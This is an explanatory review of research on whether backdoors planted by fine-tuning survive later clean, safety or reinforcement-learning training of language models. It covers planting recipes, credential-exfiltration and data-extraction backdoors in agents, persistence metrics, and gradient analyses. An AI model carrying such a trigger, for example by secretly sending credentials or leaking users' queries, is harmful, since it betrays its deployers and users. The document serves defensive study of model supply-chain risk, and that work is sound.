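# Whether backdoors planted by fine-tuning survive later training of a language model

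## What a planted backdoor is and how its survival is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. This pattern, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a date, a comment in code, or even the length of the prompt. The behaviour it produces is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

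Backdoors matter because few organisations train a large language model from scratch. Many take a model that another party has released and train it further for their own purposes. They receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If the supplier planted a backdoor, or someone else planted one by tampering with the supplier's training data, the new owner inherits it without knowing. The owner's further training changes the weights again, but it isn't designed to remove the backdoor and may or may not do so.

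### How fine-tuning plants a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmless backdoor. The model writes in English until the trigger appears, then switches to German. This switch is the target behaviour, and a user who never types the trigger sees an ordinary English-language model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the desired answer, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. To plant the language switch, an attacker adds examples whose input contains the trigger and whose answer is in German. With only these examples, the model could learn to answer everything in German, so the attacker also includes clean examples, which have the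 same sort of input without the trigger and an answer in English. Only the trigger predicts the answer's language across the mixed set, so the model learns to associate the trigger with German.

Published experiments follow this recipe closely. Souly and colleagues planted a more serious backdoor, one that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They mixed ordinary instructions with equal numbers of harmful questions with and without the trigger, pairing the triggered questions with compliant answers and the rest with refusals. Whether the backdoor took hold depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, so a buyer should not be reassured that only a tiny share of a training set was suspect.

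*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses even more closely matched pairs to train software agents, which read code, run commands and edit files. Each pair contains two copies of the same stretch of an agent's work. One copy includes the trigger and ends with a command that sends a file of credentials to an outside server. The other has no trigger and ends with the agent's normal next action.

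### From the supplied model to the deployed one

Zhan and colleagues describe the route to deployment as a chain of four models:

clean model → backdoored model → model after supervised fine-tuning → model after reinforcement learning

The attacker controls the first arrow and the developer controls the other two. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In this scenario, the attacker knows what kind of work the developer plans for the model and which agent software it will run in, but has not seen the developer's training data. After deployment, the attacker only needs to put the trigger where the agent will read it, such as in a file in a code repository.

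Downstream training is any training done after the backdoor is planted, by someone who does not know about it. Clean fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning on data that contains neither the trigger nor the target behaviour, such as solved programming tasks. Safety fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model of human preferences supplies the reward. Task-reward RL rewards success at a task, such as fixing a bug. Adversarial training searches for inputs that draw out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Some developers also continue pretraining, training the model again to predict the next piece of text, on a large new body of documents. A developer can let downstream training change every weight (full fine-tuning) or freeze the original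 weights and train only a small addition to them, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long chain of this kind in a commercial product, the coding model that Cursor trained for its AI code editor. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. It continued the pretraining on a mixture made up mostly of code and ended that stage with a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on programming problems in an imitation of its own product, updating all the parameters.

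Composer 2, which Cursor trained from another party's weights, is not a case of a backdoor, but it shows what a developer looks at when choosing a base model. Cursor's researchers compared candidates on coding knowledge, state tracking, how efficiently they ran, and how well they predicted Cursor's internal code. These criteria are sensible for a coding model, but a backdoored model could do well on all of them if no test input contained the trigger.

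A single number can't easily describe how much of the supplied model remains after such a process. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). A figure in the technical report points the other way, because the weight changes at each step of reinforcement learning were small enough to compress to a handful of gigabytes for a model of a trillion parameters. Neither number measures whether a particular inherited behaviour would survive. A backdoor can disappear after a modest amount of training or survive a great deal of it, so one has to test for it directly.

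People who use the final product may not know that there was a supplier. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention the Kimi base, which users discovered themselves. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, later called the omission "a miss". Moonshot's Kimi account, quoted by Willison (2026), described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor then built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint. By November 2026 the origin of such models had become a political issue. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results of an inquiry by two committees of the US House of Representatives into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Cursor had told the committees that it would explore phasing out those models, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that its reason was geopolitical risk.

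### The rates that researchers report

The basic measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. For the language switch, it is the share of prompts containing the trigger after which the model writes in German.

Attack success rate (ASR) means little by itself, because a model that showed the target behaviour on every input would score 100%. Researchers therefore also measure the false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger (clean inputs) on which the model shows the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues report clean accuracy, which is 100% minus the false trigger rate. One of the models that Zhan and colleagues built for comparison produced the target command on 99% of clean inputs, which any tester would quickly notice.

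Near-trigger accuracy covers cases between the ones those two rates measure. It is how often the model correctly ignores a pattern that resembles the trigger but doesn't match it. If the trigger were a three-word phrase, a near-trigger might have one word changed. High near-trigger accuracy means that the backdoor responds to the exact trigger and little else, which helps the attacker keep it hidden. If accuracy is low, a defender has some chance of finding the backdoor with a rough guess at the trigger.

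Each rate also depends on how the tester decides that the target behaviour has occurred. A particular command is easy to recognise, but compliance with a harmful request is a matter of judgement. Souly and colleagues used another language model to judge this, so its mistakes affect the reported rate.

The placement of the trigger can matter even more. Zhan and colleagues cut off 100 records of agent work, inserted the trigger, had the model write one continuation of each, and checked whether the continuation contained the target command. They ran the same test on 100 counterparts without the trigger. In one version of the test they put the trigger at a random place in the record, and in another they put it at the earliest possible place. After the same clean fine-tuning, their 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 20% in the random version and 2% in the early one. The early version alone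 would have suggested that the backdoor was nearly gone. An ASR therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and only figures from the same test can safely be compared. Even a rate of zero can come from a backdoor that is still in the model but inactive.

### Persistence, and the trouble with ratios

Persistence is how much of the backdoor remains after downstream training. One can give it as the ASR that is left, or as a ratio:

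persistence ratio = ASR after downstream training ÷ ASR before it

The ratio is useful for comparing kinds of training, since it removes differences in where each backdoor started. It is a poor guide to danger for the same reason. Take two invented models:

| Invented model | ASR before | ASR after | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| B | 95% | 57% | 60% |

The attack succeeds only 4% of the time on Model A, even though the model kept its whole backdoor. It succeeds more than half the time on Model B, which lost two fifths of its backdoor. Ranking the models by the share of the backdoor that survived would therefore wrongly favor deploying Model B.

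A persistence ratio can be interpreted only if the reader knows which model's attack success rate (ASR) is the denominator. In the random-position test, the 30-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues had an ASR of 100% after planting, 7% after clean fine-tuning and 8% after the reinforcement learning that followed. The ratio for the reinforcement learning alone is 8 ÷ 7, or about 114%, which suggests that the backdoor survived well, but the ratio for the whole chain is 8%. Both are correct, because the ratios of successive stages multiply (0.07 × 1.14 is about 0.08). It is better to report the ASR itself at each stage, as Zhan and colleagues do.

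A low ASR can still be a problem for whoever deploys the model. If an agent carries out the target behaviour on 7% of its encounters with the trigger, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in ten encounters is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. An attacker can therefore make up for an unreliable backdoor by planting the trigger in many files.

### What 100 test prompts can show

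ASR is an estimate from a sample, and the sample is often about 100 prompts. The uncertainty this leaves is larger than the neat percentages suggest. A standard way to express it is the Wilson 95% interval, a range of true rates compatible with the observed count. If p is the observed share, n the number of prompts and z = 1.96, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

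For 20 successes in 100 prompts, p is 0.20. The term z²/2n is 0.019, the part after the ± sign comes to 0.081, and the divisor is 1.038. The limits are therefore (0.219 − 0.081) ÷ 1.038 and (0.219 + 0.081) ÷ 1.038, or about 13% and 29%. The same calculation gives the other rows here:

| Successes in 100 prompts | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 13% to 29% |
| 7 | about 3% to 14% |
| 0 | 0% to almost 4% |

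The last row matters most to anyone judging an inherited model. The simpler textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when there are no successes, which wrongly suggests certainty. A backdoor that fires on 2% of triggered inputs will produce no hits in 100 prompts about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 prompts and no hits, the upper limit falls to about 0.4%. False trigger rates need the same caution. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers among their 100 clean inputs at any point in the reinforcement learning, but a rate of a few per cent is still possible, and that would be conspicuous in a product that handles millions of requests.

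Small differences between stages are mostly within this uncertainty. The rise from 7% to 8% is one extra success in 100 prompts, which is no reason to think that reinforcement learning strengthened the backdoor. The ratio of the two rates, 114%, is even less certain because it combines the error in both counts. A rough calculation that treats the counts as independent gives a range of about 40% to 300% for the true ratio. But the fall from 100% to 7% during clean fine-tuning is far too large for sampling error to explain.

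The Wilson interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. Repeating the training with the data in a different random order would produce a model with a different ASR, and testing the first model on more prompts would not measure that difference. Souly and colleagues accounted for this in their fine-tuning experiments by running each configuration five times and highlighting the median. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the rises in ASR they saw during reinforcement learning would reproduce.

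## What further fine-tuning on clean data does to a backdoor

Clean data contains no triggers, so no training example directly contradicts a backdoored model's learned response to them. Backdoors often fade anyway, but by how much varies across published experiments. In some, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 10%, and in others it stayed at 100%. Predicting whether ordinary fine-tuning will remove a backdoor requires knowing which of these experiments it resembles.

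### Results that range from 0% to 100%

Zhan and colleagues found that training on clean data removed most of the backdoor. They planted their credential-stealing backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their data came from SWE-smith, a collection of recorded attempts by software agents to fix bugs. They split it by bug, so no bug in the developer's data appeared in the attacker's data or the test, though the same code repositories could recur. The simulated developer then trained each model on 5,000 successful attempts for 3,000 updates of eight attempts each, almost five passes through the data. ASR fell from 100% to 8% on the 3B model, 20% on the 7B model and 7% on the 30B model. ASR sometimes rose again during the training.

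The same training made the two smaller models somewhat better at resolving software issues. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues, the backdoored 7B model resolved 4.3% before clean fine-tuning and 6.7% after it. The original 30B model resolved 33.7%, but planting the backdoor cut this to 6.7%, and clean fine-tuning left it at 5.3%. A developer who compared the backdoored 30B model with its published scores would probably have rejected it, so its ASR of 7% is a weak guide to what happens to a well-hidden backdoor in a larger model.

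Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, saw almost no fading. They studied agents that call tools or browse the web, with a backdoor that makes the agent send private information to an outside server. In one test, they used τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. They planted the backdoor with data from a shop, fine-tuned the model on clean data, and then tested it on airline tasks. For the clean data, they combined 70 airline examples with 930, 1,930 or 4,930 general examples of tool use to see whether more data would remove the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90%.

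Their other test used WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites. The developer trained on the same dataset the attacker had poisoned, with every poisoned example removed. Boisvert and colleagues chose this as a strong defence because it shows the model legitimate behaviour in the same setting the attacker used. ASR stayed at 100%. The agents' success at their real tasks improved at first, so a developer who watched only that number would have been satisfied.

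Before any clean training, the backdoored 7B model had an ASR of 98% on τ-Bench's airline tasks, while the 3B model had only 55%. An ASR above 90% after clean training therefore means the 7B model's backdoor weakened little. If the 3B model's ASR also ended above 90%, clean fine-tuning made its backdoor much more active. Perhaps the airline examples helped the agent get far enough into each task to meet the trigger, but the experiment doesn't test this.

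Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used smaller models and a simpler target behaviour. The models classified sentences as positive or negative, and the trigger made them give a stock refusal instead. Cui and colleagues mainly wanted to test a trigger they had optimised to survive, but for comparison they also used ordinary triggers built from rare tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model reads text). They then trained the models on clean examples of the same sentiment task, followed by maths problems and short programming exercises.

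The sentiment examples alone removed nearly all of the ordinary backdoor in two of the three models. ASR fell from 46% to 0% in a 1.5B Qwen model and from 87% to 4% in a 1B Llama model, but only from 100% to 70% in a 0.5B Qwen model. After the maths and programming stage, the 1.5B model was still at 0%, the 1B model was at 2%, and the 0.5B model had less than 30% of its starting rate. Cui and colleagues mixed 2,000 clean sentiment examples into this later stage for the two larger models, so it was not purely a test of unrelated data.

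| Test | Clean data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B | Attempts at other bugs | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | Attempts at other bugs | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30B | Attempts at other bugs | 100% | 7% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench, 7B | General tool use, a few airline tasks | 98% | above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | The attacker's dataset without the poison | 100% | 100% |
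| Cui and colleagues, 0.5B | Same sentiment task | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues, 1B | Same sentiment task | 87% | 4% |
| Cui and colleagues, 1.5B | Same sentiment task | 46% | 0% |

### The amount of poison

The amount of poisoned data is an obvious possible explanation. Boisvert and colleagues tested persistence on models trained with high poison rates, 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. A rate of 5% was enough to plant the backdoor, giving their 7B model an attack success rate of 99.7% on shop tasks.

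But the other groups used similar doses. Zhan and colleagues trained on matched pairs, so half of their examples carried the trigger, and Cui and colleagues used 40%. Zhan and colleagues had 2,345 poisoned examples and Cui and colleagues had 2,000. Boisvert and colleagues count 100 poisoned examples as 2.5%, so their 50% on τ-Bench comes to about 2,000. The dose therefore can't explain why about 2,000 poisoned examples left an ASR of 20% in one 7B agent and more than 90% in another.

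The poisoning rate could still matter within a single set-up. None of the three groups planted the same backdoor at several rates and then gave each model the same clean fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the τ-Bench backdoor would have survived as well at 5%. That lower rate would be closer to the situation of an attacker who tampers with someone else's dataset and can't supply half of it.

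### How far the clean training can move the weights

The experiments differ much more in how hard the developer trained. Two settings matter here. One is the number of updates, which is the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the number of examples per update. The other is the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. Most language-model training uses optimisers of the Adam family, which rescale each weight's step so that a single update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The product of the two settings is then a rough ceiling on how far any one weight can travel:

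maximum movement ≈ number of updates × learning rate

Boisvert and colleagues made two passes through the clean τ-Bench data with 32 examples per update, or about 60 updates for 1,000 examples and about 310 for 5,000. Their WebArena training used 128 examples per update, so two passes through all 45,000 examples would take about 700 updates.

| Test | Clean updates | Learning rate | Maximum movement |
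|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.15 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | up to about 700 | 0.00001 to 0.00002 | up to about 0.014 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | about 60 to 310 | 0.000001 | about 0.00006 to 0.0003 |

By this measure, the developer simulated by Zhan and colleagues could move the weights about 500 times as far as the most thorough developer in the τ-Bench test. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, clean fine-tuning could move the weights about three times as far as the attacker's training could, but on τ-Bench it could move them only about a twentieth as far. The τ-Bench experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning.

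That makes the τ-Bench data tiers less informative than they seem. Boisvert and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while holding the learning rate fixed, which is the best-controlled comparison of data size in these papers, although the share of airline examples fell from 7% to 1.4% as the total grew. They showed that going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples doesn't remove the backdoor at a very low learning rate. Developers can't conclude much from this about training at higher learning rates, but those who use one just as low, perhaps to protect the model's other abilities, should assume that the backdoor is still there.

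The WebArena result is harder to explain this way. The learning rate was in the same range as the attacker's, and the number of updates could have been nearly as large, yet ASR stayed at 100%. The maximum number of updates was still about a tenth of the maximum in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, so training intensity may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

The learning rate has not been tested as a separate cause. Zhan and colleagues kept it at one value throughout their clean fine-tuning, and Cui and colleagues don't report theirs. Boisvert and colleagues used a rate ten times higher in one τ-Bench experiment, and ASR stayed at 100%, but they also switched from full fine-tuning to LoRA. To separate the causes, an experimenter would need to vary the learning rate and the number of updates independently, starting from the same backdoored model.

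### Different ways of counting a success

Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Zhan and colleagues scored a single continuation of each triggered record, while Boisvert and colleagues had the agent work through whole tasks and measured how often it carried out the malicious action. If the trigger stays in its context for several steps, an agent has several chances to carry out that action.

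Zhan and colleagues found that the backdoor in their 7B model fired on 20% of single opportunities. At that rate, it would fire at least once in about 89% of tasks that offered ten independent opportunities (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real opportunities within one task are unlikely to be independent, because the model sees much the same text each time, so the true increase would be smaller. Still, two laboratories could correctly report 20% and nearly 90% for the same model if one measured single opportunities and the other measured whole tasks.

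The whole-task figure is usually closer to the risk after deployment, since an attacker doesn't care at which step the agent sends the file. A single-continuation test underestimates the risk over a long session.

### Clean data close to the backdoor's setting

The evidence is mixed on whether clean data from the attacker's own setting works best. It might, because it shows the model the right behaviour in the situations where the backdoor would fire. In two of Cui and colleagues' three models, clean sentiment examples nearly eliminated the effect of ordinary triggers planted in the same sentiment task. On WebArena, clean data that matched the attacker's as closely as possible had no effect on the backdoor.

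Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of closeness almost in isolation. They took the 1.5B model with their optimised trigger, which still had an ASR of 100% after the first round of clean sentiment training, and fine-tuned it on maths and programming. ASR fell to 67% without any sentiment examples but stayed at 100% when 2,000 clean ones were added. Accuracy on the sentiment task was also higher with the added examples, at 88% compared with 81% without them.

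Cui and colleagues conclude that whatever a developer does to preserve an old skill can preserve a backdoor attached to that skill. This is plausible, and it matters because developers often mix in old data to keep a model from forgetting old skills. The comparison has two weaknesses. Adding examples also adds training updates, and they chose the trigger so that training on the sentiment task would support it. An ordinary trigger might not benefit in the same way, and the sentiment training had already removed nearly all of the ordinary backdoor from the same model.

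A different kind of closeness appears in an earlier version of the experiment by Zhan and colleagues. In that version they had not separated the data by bug, so the attacker's data, the developer's data and the test could share tasks. The training procedure and settings were the same as in the main experiment. Much more of the backdoor survived:

| Model and test | Separate tasks | Overlapping tasks |
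|---|---|---|
| 3B, trigger at a random place | 8% | 49% |
| 7B, trigger at a random place | 20% | 40% |
| 7B, trigger at the earliest place | 2% | 51% |

The attacker's data shared only two complete records with the developer's data and one with the test. Two records among thousands can't plausibly account for a jump from 8% to 49%. But Zhan and colleagues counted only exact matches, so they would have missed different attempts at the same bug, and there could be many of those.

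If shared tasks are the cause, the test prompts may have resembled the examples the attacker used to plant the backdoor, which made it easier to set off. Or the developer's data may have resembled the attacker's clean examples, so that training on it disturbed less of what the attacker had taught. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the change of split altered all the datasets at once. Chance may also have played some part, because Zhan and colleagues used a single random seed for their main 3B and 7B runs.

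The version with overlapping data may be more realistic for someone judging an inherited model, because developers and attackers draw on the same public datasets. Zhan and colleagues expect partial overlap in practice. If so, their main result, with attack success rates of 7% to 20%, is nearer the best a developer could hope for from this amount of training.

### More of the same data, and new data

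Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could remove the rest of the backdoor by training longer. They gave the 7B model, which had an ASR of 20%, another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 successful attempts. Its ASR fell to 17%, a change that sampling error alone could produce with 100 test prompts. They then trained a copy saved near the end of that run for 800 more updates on the same data, and its ASR stayed at 16% throughout. By then the model had been through the data about eleven times, and the passes after the first five had almost no effect. Because the data and the learning rate stayed the same, this run isolates the effect of repetition fairly well, at least for one model and one backdoor.

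New data had a much larger effect. Starting from the same saved copy, Zhan and colleagues trained on 4,871 new attempts covering bugs absent from all the earlier datasets. After 3,100 updates, ASR had fallen from 17% to 2%. With 100 test prompts, the 95% ranges are about 11% to 25% for the starting figure and 0.6% to 7% for the final one, so the fall is unlikely to be sampling noise.

The cause is less certain, because the run on new data was longer than the run on old data, and its examples were both new and failed attempts, in which the agent had not fixed the bug. Length can be ruled out, since an equally long run on the old data had lowered ASR by only three points, but either of the other two differences could be the cause. Training on failed attempts might weaken a model's habits in general, including the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues did not establish that the agent could still do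 its job afterwards, so a developer who copied this recipe might end up with a safer but less capable model.

An explanation based on whether the clean data is new to the model would fit other results. Once a model has fitted its training data, further training on that data corrects little, so it is unlikely to disturb whatever else the model learned. The WebArena developer trained on examples that the model had already seen while the attacker was planting the backdoor. On this explanation, the training that Boisvert and colleagues intended as a strong defence largely repeated earlier training, which makes the surviving ASR of 100% less surprising.

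The sentiment results show that the novelty of the clean data can't be the only factor. Cui and colleagues planted their backdoors with a poisoned version of the same dataset they later used for clean training, yet the backdoors with ordinary triggers still disappeared from the two larger models. Those two backdoors were weaker from the start, with ASRs of 46% and 87%. A backdoor's initial strength probably determines how much clean training it can withstand, and new data may matter mainly for backdoors that have already survived the first few passes.

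### A backdoor that grows with clean fine-tuning

In all these experiments the attacker fixed the target behaviour in advance. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor whose output depends on the developer's own data. Before releasing the model, the attacker uses their own data to train it to respond to a special instruction, the trigger, by repeating a query from its training data word for word. Once a developer has fine-tuned the model on private data and put it online, the attacker sends the instruction and receives the developer's queries.

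The attack relies on a common default in supervised fine-tuning. Several open-source training frameworks score the model's predictions on the query as well as the answer, rather than on the answer alone, and this makes the model memorise the queries. Fine-tuning on clean data might therefore weaken the instruction's effect, but it also teaches the model the queries that the instruction extracts.

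Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3B to 32B parameters on downstream datasets of 5,000 examples, where over 99% of the queries were absent from the attacker's data. An attacker with no knowledge of the dataset recovered up to 76.3% of the queries exactly, and one who knew the opening word of every query recovered up to 94.9%.

To see whether longer fine-tuning would remove the backdoor, they trained a 7B model for one to ten passes and measured how closely its outputs matched real queries:

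match ratio = 2 × length of the shared opening ÷ (length of the real query + length of the output)

The ratio is 100% when the two texts are identical and 0% when they differ from the first word.

| Passes through the developer's data | Average match ratio | Best of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 22.9% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 44.2% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 86.7% |

The leak grew with training, quickly up to about the fifth pass and slowly after the seventh or eighth. The trend is more reliable than the exact levels, because the paper's main results give an average of only 29.8% for the same kind of model, dataset and number of passes. The match ratio also depends on the strength of the backdoor and how well the model has memorised the queries, so it could rise even as the backdoor weakened somewhat, if memorisation grew faster. This distinction doesn't matter to the developer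 whose data leaks.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the developer's data need not resemble the attacker's, and they tested this with maths problems. The table for that experiment contains exactly the same figures as the one for their finance dataset, which suggests a copying error. A separate experiment in the paper gives better support. An 8B model backdoored with general instructions and then fine-tuned on maths problems reached an average match ratio of 50.9%.

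That experiment also tested a defence, differentially private training, which adds noise to each update so that the model can't memorise individual examples. The match ratio dropped to about 1%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 14.0% to 4.6% or lower, depending on the amount of noise. Scoring only the answers during fine-tuning should protect against the attack with far less loss of accuracy, because the attack depends on the model memorising queries and this removes the pressure to do so. Zhan and colleagues' simulated developer already trained this way, computing the loss only on text that the agent had written.

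## Why a backdoor fades when its trigger is absent from the data

Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the data, because the weights that produce the response to the trigger also help process clean inputs. Updating those weights on clean data therefore changes the response to the trigger too. Depending on the backdoor and the data, this change can weaken the backdoor, strengthen it or leave it intact.

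### Weights that serve both behaviours

A toy model with two weights can reproduce the effect. Suppose it chooses between English and German, as in the language-switch backdoor, based on a score. The score is the shared weight, plus the trigger weight if the prompt contains the trigger. The probability of German is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means 50%.

Suppose the attacker's training leaves the shared weight at −4 and the trigger weight at 8. A prompt without the trigger then scores −4, and the model answers in German 1.8% of the time. Adding the trigger raises the score to +4 and the rate of German answers to 98%.

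A developer now trains this model on clean prompts with English answers. The trigger weight plays no part in these prompts, so training never changes it. The shared weight does change, because lowering it makes English a little more probable on clean prompts, and each reduction also lowers the score of a triggered prompt. With a learning rate of 1, training goes as follows:

| Clean steps | Shared weight | Trigger weight | German without trigger | German with trigger |
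|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 8 | 1.8% | 98% |
| 1,000 | −7.0 | 8 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 2,900 | −8.0 | 8 | 0.03% | 50% |
| 8,000 | −9.0 | 8 | 0.01% | 27% |

The fading slows because the model soon gets nearly every clean prompt right, which leaves little error for later steps to correct. Something like this may explain why the attack success rate barely changed when Zhan and colleagues kept training their 7B model on the same data.

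Real models have billions of weights, and probably none of them responds only to the trigger, but the same principle applies to them, and to any earlier skill. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) relates the loss of backdoors under full fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities because training for a new task can overwrite the old associations.

In the toy model, the trigger weight is still 8 at the end, so the model still detects the trigger but no longer acts on it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result in agents. Later fine-tuning could erase, preserve or partly degrade the link between trigger and action, but it could also leave the model recognising the trigger while taking a different action.

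Backdoors differ in how much they share with a model's ordinary processing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the internal signal of a harmless trigger that switches an 8-billion-parameter model's output from English to French. The model's makers had planted the trigger during pretraining. Its signal travelled along directions that the model's ordinary language processing does not interfere with. Clean training might therefore barely affect a backdoor like this, but that is an inference from the signal's path, not a result about further training.

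### The effect of a single clean step

A short calculation shows when a clean step helps a backdoor and when it harms it. It needs a measure of how well the model has learned the backdoor, and the usual one is the backdoor loss:

L = −average of ln(probability of the target behaviour, given the trigger)

The loss L is 0 if the model is certain to show the target behaviour, about 0.69 if the probability is 50%, and about 1.6 if it is 20%. Clean training therefore weakens the backdoor when it raises L.

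Training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient of a loss, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Here w denotes all the weights, b the gradient of the backdoor loss, and c the gradient of the developer's clean loss. The developer computes only c, because they don't know the backdoor exists.

1. A clean training step of size η (the learning rate) moves the weights against the clean gradient: w′ = w − ηc.
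2. For any small change d in the weights, the backdoor loss changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times its entry in b. This sum is the inner product b · d, so L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + b · d.
3. In this case d is −ηc, which gives L(w′) ≈ L(w) − η(b · c).

Let b be the gradient of the backdoor loss and c the gradient of the clean loss. If b · c is positive, the clean step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor, and if it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. Only weights with nonzero entries in both gradients contribute to b · c.

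In the toy model, the clean gradient is (0.018, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−0.018, −0.018). Their inner product is about −0.00032, so one step on clean data with a learning rate of 1 should raise the backdoor loss by about 0.00032. The exact rise is 0.00033.

The same inner product describes how any two training examples affect each other. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses the term transfer when learning one example helps with another, and interference when it hurts. Both effects can be larger when the examples share more weights. In these terms, clean training weakens a backdoor through interference and strengthens it through transfer.

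### Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues turned the formula into two quantities that one can measure before any clean training. Backdoor strength depends on the starting loss:

S = −ln(L + a tiny constant)

Gradient compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the direction of the backdoor gradient:

C = (b · c) ÷ ‖b‖

After one clean step, the backdoor loss changes by about −η × ‖b‖ × C, where ‖b‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

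When the model is nearly certain to produce the target behaviour, e^S is about the odds in favour of it. Zhan and colleagues measured a strength of 10.9 in their ordinary backdoored 7B model, which means odds of about 54,000 to 1. A strength of 14.3 means odds of about 1.6 million to 1. A model with either strength would show an ASR of 100% in any test of practical size, so ASR at release can't distinguish a backdoor that will fade from one that is far more firmly established.

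The odds may also explain why the logarithm is the right scale. If each clean step lowers the logarithm of the odds by a similar amount, as the early steps in the toy model roughly do, the stronger backdoor has 14.3 units to lose and the weaker one only 10.9. The losses themselves start at 0.0000006 and 0.000018, a difference that could hardly affect survival when the target behaviour still has a probability of 20% at a loss of 1.6.

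### From one step to a whole training run

The ordinary backdoored 7B model had a compatibility of −0.079, and the developer's learning rate was 0.00005. The calculation also needs the length of the backdoor gradient, so assume that it is 0.01. The change in the backdoor loss after one clean step is then:

−0.00005 × 0.01 × (−0.079) ≈ +0.00000004

The loss starts at about 0.0000185, so this is a rise of about 0.2%. The loss would rise whatever length we assumed, because lengths are positive and the compatibility is negative. The first clean step should therefore weaken the backdoor, and ASR did fall over the whole run.

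The size of the fall is another matter. One way to extend the calculation to the developer's 3,000 steps is to add the same rise at every step. Another is to let the rise grow with the loss. When a model is nearly certain, the gradient of this kind of loss is roughly proportional to the loss, so a weakened backdoor loses ground faster in absolute terms. The two methods give very different probabilities for the target behaviour at the end:

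| Assumption about later steps | Gradient length 0.01 | Gradient length 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rise at every step | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Rise grows in proportion to the loss | 98.9% | 0.1% |

Under the second assumption, doubling the guessed length changes the predicted result from an almost intact backdoor to one that is almost gone. The formula can't show which outcome to expect, because it describes the gradients only at the starting point and not how they change.

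The first-order formula also leaves out curvature. Once a backdoor is well learned, the weights are near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change. Yet any sizeable movement of the weights is likely to raise that loss, so clean training can weaken a backdoor just by moving the weights a long way. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes slow decay of this kind in small models trained on an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning on text generated without some of the grammar's rules, the models soon stopped using those rules, but the internal features behind them decayed much later, as noisy training steps kept shifting the weights.

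The optimiser is another difference between the formula and the experiment. The derivation assumes a step of exactly −ηc, but the simulated developer used AdamW. AdamW rescales its steps, so they can differ from −ηc in both size and direction, and compatibility computed from c doesn't account for this.

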